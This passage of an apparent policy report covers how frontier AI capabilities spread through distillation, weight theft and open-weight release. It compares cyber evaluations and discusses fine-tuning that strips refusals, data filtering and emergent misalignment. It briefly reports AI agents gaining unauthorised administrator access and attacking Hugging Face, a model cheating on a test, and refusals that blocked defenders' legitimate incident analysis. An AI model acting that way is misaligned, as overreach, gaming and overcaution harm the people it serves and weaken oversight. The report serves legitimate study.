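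Epoch doubts that talent explains much, because the richest firms pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does and can hire from their rivals. It also doubts that distillation can replace a follower's own research. Developing strong reasoning across many tasks usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A distiller also has to wait for the teacher model's release and then train, perhaps for three months, while the leader develops newer models. Distillation also requires access to the teacher model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

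### Whether the hardest skills transfer

Distillation may pass on common skills better than the hardest ones. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 7 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it scored 55.5%, compared with R1's 79.8%. But it was also much smaller than R1, and its size may explain the larger gap on AIME better than distillation does.

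Kimi K3 is a better test because it is very large. It does well on general benchmarks but is much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so such a dataset would contain few examples of hacking. If so, K3 is weak at hacking because Moonshot could not get enough examples from Claude, not because the skill is too hard to copy. Moonshot may also simply have put less effort into cyber training.

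Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is evidence that a developer can use distillation to target and acquire difficult skills. Anthropic says Zhipu set hacking challenges for another American firm's top model and collected the solutions. US government testers later judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of that ability came from distillation.

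Filtering dangerous topics may not be enough. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps in those areas too. Distillation does not copy the safeguards, so a distiller who wants a safe model has to train it to refuse dangerous requests and build monitoring for it.

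### How far developers can block it

Developers have started treating distillation as a security problem. Anthropic links suspicious accounts to one another, requires proof of identity, blocks requests that try to extract reasoning and, since September, charges for some of the requests it blocks. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures have reduced the amount of data that distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* stresses that this is the company's own measurement on its own platform. The estimate does not show that distillers gave up or failed to find another supplier.

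A reduction at the lower end of that range may not be decisive. Epoch thinks MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 90% reduction would have left 10 billion, more than the 4 billion that were enough for R1, while a 99% reduction would have left 1 billion. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's estimate covers only reasoning tokens.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a steeper fall in an internal test. In that test, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

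Hiding the reasoning may help less than this suggests. OpenAI also trained two student models from the same base model, one on a teacher model's exact reasoning and the other on what customers normally see. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the first student usually did better after initial fine-tuning. After further training, the first did better only with the largest amount of computation tested, and the second did better with smaller amounts. What customers normally see therefore seems to contain much of what a distiller needs.

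Distillers can also switch to a different model. Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Distillers can also buy conversations that legitimate customers have had with a model. Even if one careful provider protects its own model, followers can still learn from the most capable model that a less careful provider sells.

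### Theft of model weights

Someone who has a model's weights can bypass any filter on its answers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, define five security levels according to which attackers each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
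| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable services | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

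In 2024, RAND's researchers thought SL5 was out of reach and would require help from governments. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had designed its stronger protections to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted it. That aim is close to SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels as targets, rising to SL4 for a system that could fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind may not have met these targets, and outsiders can rarely inspect either company's defences.

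AI is also making these categories less reliable, since they measure attackers partly by headcount. Anthropic reports that lone criminals now sustain hacking campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. If agents can replace most of a team, a syndicate with $1 million may be able to attempt attacks that RAND expected from an intelligence service. The attacker may also be a model already inside the company. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Good protection against insiders should have prevented this.

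The best-known leaks came from people the developer had trusted. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In early 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. Other cases involved information instead of weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read an internal OpenAI discussion forum the year before, and American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking secrets about the company's AI hardware. Criminals also steal customers' access keys, which let them use a closed model until someone cancels the keys. None of these people is known to have taken the weights of a leading closed model, but a spy who did so would have good reason to hide it.

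The largest open models take up about a terabyte, and closed ones may be similar in size. Copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. A developer can therefore gain time to notice a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

### Which route is harder to contain

Distillation takes time and leaves traces. The distiller has to keep buying answers from the provider, which can limit what the student model learns by raising the price, closing accounts or withholding its best model. Cutting off access doesn't affect models the distiller has already trained, and Chinese firms often publish theirs.

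Someone who steals a frontier model gets all its abilities at once, including those that safeguards hide from customers. The thief can also distil the model without paying or being watched. Changing passwords afterwards may prevent a second theft, but nobody can take back the first copy.

Stealing a model's weights doesn't give the thief the training methods or the staff who understand them, and the stolen model falls behind as its developer builds better ones. A thief with few chips cannot run the model at scale, though a few cyberattacks or help with a weapon may not require much computing power. Theft therefore suits an actor who needs one dangerous ability once, while a state that wants a lasting AI industry gains more from learning to train its own models.

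## Claude Mythos Preview: how long restricted access delays others

A developer can stop distillers from copying a dangerous ability by not putting the model on general sale. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than earlier models at breaking into software. It let only selected organisations use the model, for defence. Open-weight models have been catching up since, so the case gives a rough idea of how long such a restriction delays others.

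### Why Anthropic held the model back

According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), Mythos Preview can take a program and a short instruction and return a report with a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to attack the program. It reads the code, forms ideas about where the program might fail and tests them. This work used to take a skilled researcher weeks. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking. The ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, so other developers will probably reach it too, whether or not they are trying to.

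On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair software flaws before attackers used them. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and they could use the model on their own and open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and in June about 150 more in over 15 countries. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and said it would not make the model generally available. Its terms already excluded firms controlled from China or Russia.

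According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest cyber models to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before such abilities become widely available. This plan assumes that other developers will catch up.

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A few days later, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of its existing model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted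 new model* (2026).

GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI rates it above Astra on most cyber tasks and trains its Cyber models to refuse less often when a task could help either attackers or defenders. Daybreak has two tiers. Blue customers get help with defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, while Red customers can also simulate attacks. At first, only a small group of approved Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber. Google has a similar programme, in which vetted defenders can use its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

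Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview entirely, but OpenAI sells Astra to the public with safeguards and gives only vetted users a less restricted version. OpenAI's approach therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, whereas someone with no access to Mythos Preview cannot try to get around its refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

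### Measurements of the cyber gap

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from some suited to a technically trained beginner to others that usually require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, each with up to 2.5 million tokens. AISI then looked for earlier closed models with similar success rates and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

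AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been the best model of its time. AISI puts the overall gap at four to seven months. In internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

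These comparisons aren't enough to predict when an open model will match Mythos Preview. Both open models matched closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. If an advance is unusually large, other developers may take longer than before to reproduce it.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 later in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Mosk cites AISI averages of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview on the same kind of 32-step attack, which would put K3 roughly level with Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

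K3 did much worse at writing exploits. The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score includes credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash. The Decoder reported that K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

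Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, came closer. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US standards institute NIST put it about four months behind leading US systems. Epoch AI's November estimate was six to seven months. In a test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Chance could easily produce a difference of six. If the test is representative, the open model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits within about five months of Anthropic's announcement.

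GLM-5.3 did less well at long attacks. Irregular, an AI security company, found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. In separate assessments, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 and Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12. The scenarios were not identical, so the results are not directly comparable, but the difference is large.

A test in November made the gap look smaller. Vals, an AI evaluation company, had models attack two simulated corporate networks. DeepSeek's model achieved 73% of the objectives, and a restricted OpenAI model, which Mediafax calls GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved 81%. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* explains that these figures are averages over the two tests. The averages hide a substantial gap in the harder test, where the models had to break into one company's network to reach another's. OpenAI's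 model achieved 27 of the 31 objectives there (87%), and DeepSeek's achieved 21 (68%). If Vals weighted the tests equally, OpenAI's model scored about 75% in the easier test and DeepSeek's about 78%.

### Why the results differ

This is partly because the tests differ in difficulty. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Zhipu's own evaluation, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It trailed both on ExploitBench, where it also had to build exploits. Once all the models do well on an easy test, the test is a poor measure of the gap between them.

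Partial credit can similarly understate the gap between models. The leading US models completed about 1.7 times as many steps of "The Last Ones" as Kimi K3, but the two best finished the whole attack six and seven times out of ten, while K3 finished it once. Ten runs give only a rough success rate, but the models clearly differ more in completed attacks than in average progress. Vals counted objectives, so its scores of 73% and 81% may also hide a larger difference in completed attacks.

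When AISI and CAISI compared the US models with K3, they switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure maximum ability. A criminal with an ordinary account gets the protected version, which may be less useful than a weaker model that doesn't refuse. This could explain part of a November result from A Security, an Israeli firm. It planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and used different models to run its attack software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine. None of the five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI found more than 86% per run on average. But the test did not include Mythos Preview, so it does not show that open models have overtaken the restricted ones.

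Another difference is how long a model may work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the gap between two of the company's models on a version of ExploitBench narrowed when the company doubled the limit from 300 turns to 600. A low limit can make a slow model look incapable, but more tokens do not always help. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled.

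The software around a model can matter even more. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models on simulated attacks, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, 67 points behind Mythos. When Booz Allen added an attack harness, software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. AISI did not optimise its setup for the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The Booz Allen result suggests the underestimate could sometimes be large. It also means that an attacker who can't get Mythos might make up much of the difference with better tools.

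Most of these networks also have no defenders. In "The Last Ones", a model can set off any number of alarms without consequence, which probably helps clumsy models most. The gap between weak and strong models might be wider against an alert security team.

AISI's newest test network, Zero Energy, is better protected, with automated protection on its computers and no deliberately planted route for an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Three months earlier, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had concluded that Astra's abilities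 did not extend to fully hardened targets. Given the missing protections, the new result does not clearly contradict this.

### What an attack costs

In these tests, the open models were usually cheaper to run.

| Test | What the price covers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | One run of 100 million tokens | About $85 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
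| Vals | One attempt | $17 to $46 (OpenAI's restricted model) | $2 to $3 (DeepSeek) |
| A Security | One confirmed flaw | $9.54 to $31.85 | $0.81 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), $10.49 (GLM-5.3) |
| Zero Energy | One successful run (median) | $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra), $429 (GPT-6 Astra) | No figure |

These prices cover different things, so they can be usefully compared only within a row. AISI based its figures for "The Last Ones" on developers' advertised prices, and A Security left out several other costs of a full scan.

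Even the expensive runs cost much less than human labour. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 20 hours of expert work in "The Last Ones" would cost $2,000. An attacker with one valuable target would therefore choose the most reliable model available, with little regard for price. A low price matters more to someone who attacks thousands of small businesses or can tolerate repeated failures. If K3's true success rate is 10% and its runs are independent, seven runs give about an even chance of at least one complete attack, and 22 give about a 90% chance. On a monitored network, the early failures might alert the defenders.

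### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that restricting access gives society an adaptation buffer but does not permanently prevent proliferation. The buffer is the time society has to prepare between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available.

Falling training costs support her view. To keep a capability scarce permanently, governments would have to police ever smaller computing clusters and prevent every capable developer in every country from publishing the weights of a model that has it. A temporary restriction requires much less of them, and it succeeds if defenders have made the important repairs by the time attackers catch up.

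Launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and GLM-5.3 came out in August. If Anthropic's exploit test compares the two models fairly, the partners had a buffer of about five months. For long attacks on whole networks, the buffer may have lasted into the autumn, since GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's scenarios.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027. He bases this on an AISI estimate that open releases trail by four to six months. Astra was first released in September, so that would be between January and March.

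Restricting access may lengthen the buffer before others catch up, as well as reserve it for defenders, because other developers can't buy the model's answers to train their own models on. But they can still distil public models, and they know from Anthropic's announcement that the capability is achievable.

### Whether defenders can patch in time

Mosk gives the best evidence so far on what defenders did with their head start. He compared the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not get access, using the public record of software flaws from January 2024 to October 2026. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, by about 36 flaws per firm each month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They also repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, despite worries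 that AI would overwhelm their staff with reports.

The size of the effect depends on which firms the participants are compared with. Anthropic chose the participants, and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch. According to a summary of his paper reprinted by Mediafax, the gain shrinks to about 40% when the participants are compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms. That comparison ends in May, before Anthropic widened access.

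Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra disclosures. The share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure started at 1.4% and fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall came from zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them. However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. If defenders disclose twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the exploited share halves even though no attacks were prevented. Mosk's data fit the view that Mythos Preview found flaws that attackers had not yet discovered, but they do not show that attacks became rarer.

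A vendor's fix protects only the users who install it, and Mosk's data do not show whether or when users did. Vendors commonly have 90 days to prepare a fix before the details become public. Suppose a model finds a flaw one month into a five-month buffer and the vendor uses all 90 days. Users then have one month to install the fix. A large company with a good security team can do that easily, but a hospital with old equipment may not be able to.

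Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. If most organisations can't meet these deadlines, a restricted release mainly protects those that were already well run.

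Better models also keep finding new flaws. The Linux Foundation had access to Mythos Preview from the start, but seven months later OpenAI said that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber had built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown. According to Shao, an attacker can use the Linux exploits only with ordinary access to the machine. The researchers also found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest that defenders can't use one buffer to fix their software for good, because each stronger model finds more flaws that they have to repair before others can find them.

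### Defenders without access

In July, Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, which had been running with reduced safeguards. It tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, but the logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. As Willison describes, the company switched to its own copy of GLM-5.2, which completed the analysis.

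Other defenders have had the same problem as Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that many were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. OpenAI's Daybreak programme should help those it has vetted, but it does less for a company that discovers an intrusion at the weekend and has never applied. Providers could reduce this problem by approving incident responders in advance, so that the responders' clients can get emergency access through them.

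Glasswing also left out the independent researchers who earn bounties for reporting valid flaws in other companies' software. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the participants' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. They were just as likely to remain active in the field, and their move probably helped firms without access to Mythos Preview.

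Chinese firms had no such access at any stage, although people around the world use Huawei and Lenovo products. Restricting access by nationality leaves those users less protected, whatever their own country's relations with China.

ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects more broadly that restricting distribution makes sense only if frontier advances happen mainly in the United States, an assumption it says models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 have disproved. This is a strong argument against expecting restriction to stop proliferation permanently, but a weaker one against using it to buy time, because both models were still well behind the best US models at hacking when the institutes tested them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, accepts that widely available models undermine policies built on controlling a few providers. The value of restriction then depends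 on how far those models lag behind the frontier, and in AISI's figures that gap has been shrinking.

Defenders can also use open models once they are released. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that Tenzai, a cybersecurity company, used Zhipu's open models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. A company can run such a model on its own machines, without sending sensitive data to a provider or asking permission. This may be the best option for firms outside the vetted programmes, but by the time they can use an open model, attackers have it too.

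## GLM, Kimi and gpt-oss: safeguards and behaviour after weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer choose who uses the model, see what they do with it or withdraw it. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, where anyone who downloads them can change it. Tests of three model families (Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss) give some idea of how much protection remains, and of how the models behave when their users intend no harm.

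### Which safeguards survive publication

Most of the protection around a closed model runs on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy comes without it.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of requests | The developer can watch for misuse | Only the new owner can watch |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | The new owner can leave them out |
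| Account bans | The developer can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Repair or withdrawal | The developer can change or switch off the model | Existing copies stay as they are |
| Trained refusals | Part of the weights | They last until someone trains them away |
| Missing knowledge | Part of the weights | It lasts until someone supplies the knowledge |

eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations running GLM-5.2 themselves have to take over access control, logging and monitoring. A bank will probably do this, but a criminal has no reason to.

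Closed models are vulnerable too. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. But it also compares two models released six months apart, and for some kinds of malicious request, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. The developer of a closed model can keep improving its defences after release, while copies of an open model keep the weaknesses they had when it was published.

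Trained refusals are especially fragile. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to make safeguards resist tampering and concludes that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undo them. That is a tiny fraction of the work of training the model.

### How often the models refuse

Some open-weight models will attempt dangerous tasks with little or no tampering. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it in offensive hacking and in dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting exploits and attacks.

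CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model helped to develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. But it seemed to resist jailbreaks, and attempts to hijack it while it worked as an agent, better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI tested only prompt-based attacks, and it notes that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards however well those safeguards resist such attacks.

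Public benchmarks can make open models look much safer than SaferAI's result does. Ubicloud, a cloud company, found that three of the four models it tested refused 96% to 99% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It warned buyers not to rely on such scores alone. The difference is probably due to the requests. Many benchmark prompts are openly malicious, whereas a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from a security tester or a thief.

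Axios reported in August that Zhipu would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls. Irregular later tested the official release on its 13 attack scenarios, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them. The delay did not make the model refuse to attack a network, but it may still have been useful, because Zhipu also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the release.

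### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testing only the version of a model that will be published reveals little about what others could turn it into. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore trained the larger version, with about 120 billion parameters, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, which assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million who could not have built such a model from scratch.

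Further training reduced gpt-oss's refusals to almost zero and left its general abilities intact. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the expert baseline. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

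Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below the "High" risk level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On external tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access.

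The model's hacking ability improved much less. After training on 264 practice challenges, it did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many tries may be feasible offline, but hardly on a monitored network.

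According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field. The company also found that other open-weight models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests, so publishing gpt-oss would add little new risk.

OpenAI ran the right kind of test on gpt-oss, but its reassuring result applies to a model from 2025. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are far more capable, even before anyone alters them. OpenAI also had only small training datasets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. OpenAI probably underestimated what the rival models could do, because it did not give them the same harmful training.

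The argument that a release adds little risk is also weaker than it looks, because small increases accumulate. If each of five releases scores 3 points higher than the best open model before it, every developer can truthfully say that it added little, but together the releases have added 15 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say that developers should also consider the absolute risk.

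### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material, instead of teaching it to withhold what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for knowledge that would help someone make a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages. The first stage let through any document containing fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious words, and more than 90% of documents passed. A small language model then read the remaining documents and judged whether each contained the unwanted knowledge. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list had caught, about 8% of the main training data.

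The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, but they did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the material that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

That is still not much work for a serious attacker. The training took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which comes to $68 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed in earlier examples. The data may cost far more. The attack used about 24,000 specialised documents from a research project whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous data would probably be harder to assemble. But once one group has made and shared such a collection, others can use it for almost nothing.

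Filtering has a clearer weakness when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each question, and the models then answered well. Circuit breaking, a training technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, could prevent this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. The model may give such an attacker only limited help, since a person who can find the right document can also read it.

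OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that a light filter is not enough. The company filtered the training data for harmful material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but the model's biology scores were still about what one would expect from its general ability. A model that sees a fact in 50 documents instead of 100 may learn it just as well. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every document on the subject, but their result comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions and may not hold for a model large enough to work out some of the missing facts.

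Filtering training data may work for removing precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for removing general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey a harmful request. In some studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. A model may need examples of bad behaviour in its training data to recognise and avoid it.

Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. This may be because much of the knowledge needed to handle a particular pathogen appears in specialised papers that most users would never miss. Hacking depends on programming, persistence and skill with tools, which customers want from a coding agent. Most of gpt-oss's failures on the hacking tests came from weaknesses in these general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Fixing these weaknesses would make the model more useful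 to customers but also better at hacking.

Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on cyberattacks from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method fully removes the risk. A model trained this way may lack specialised hacking techniques but still program well enough to relearn them.

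### When fine-tuning changes more than intended

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering cannot control a model's tendencies. If they are right, it offers little protection against misalignment. Those tendencies can also change unintentionally after release.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about the assistant's wider aims. Yet on a set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time. For example, it gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

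Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, because narrow training produced broadly harmful behaviour. In a second dataset, the code was just as insecure, but the user had requested it for a computer security class, and the model trained on that data did not become misaligned. Apparently the deception implied by the first dataset, not the faulty code itself, spread to other subjects. A third model behaved badly only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

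Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, using data such as bad medical advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a few hundred good examples were enough to repair an affected model. However, someone has to notice the problem before they can repair it.

A company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model can test each new version and refuse to run any that fail. With published weights, thousands of people can fine-tune a model on their own machines, and nobody is in a position to check the results. If 5,000 people do this and each has an independent 0.1% chance of accidentally producing a broadly misaligned model, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Most such models would probably do little damage, because a chatbot without tools can only produce text. The danger is greater if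 the owner lets the model act on a company's systems after testing only how well it does its narrow job.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards without giving a model new aims. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on harmless Wikipedia text, the protection provided by circuit breaking quickly disappeared. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge left out of their training data, which is another advantage of filtering.

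### Broken instructions and a broken sandbox

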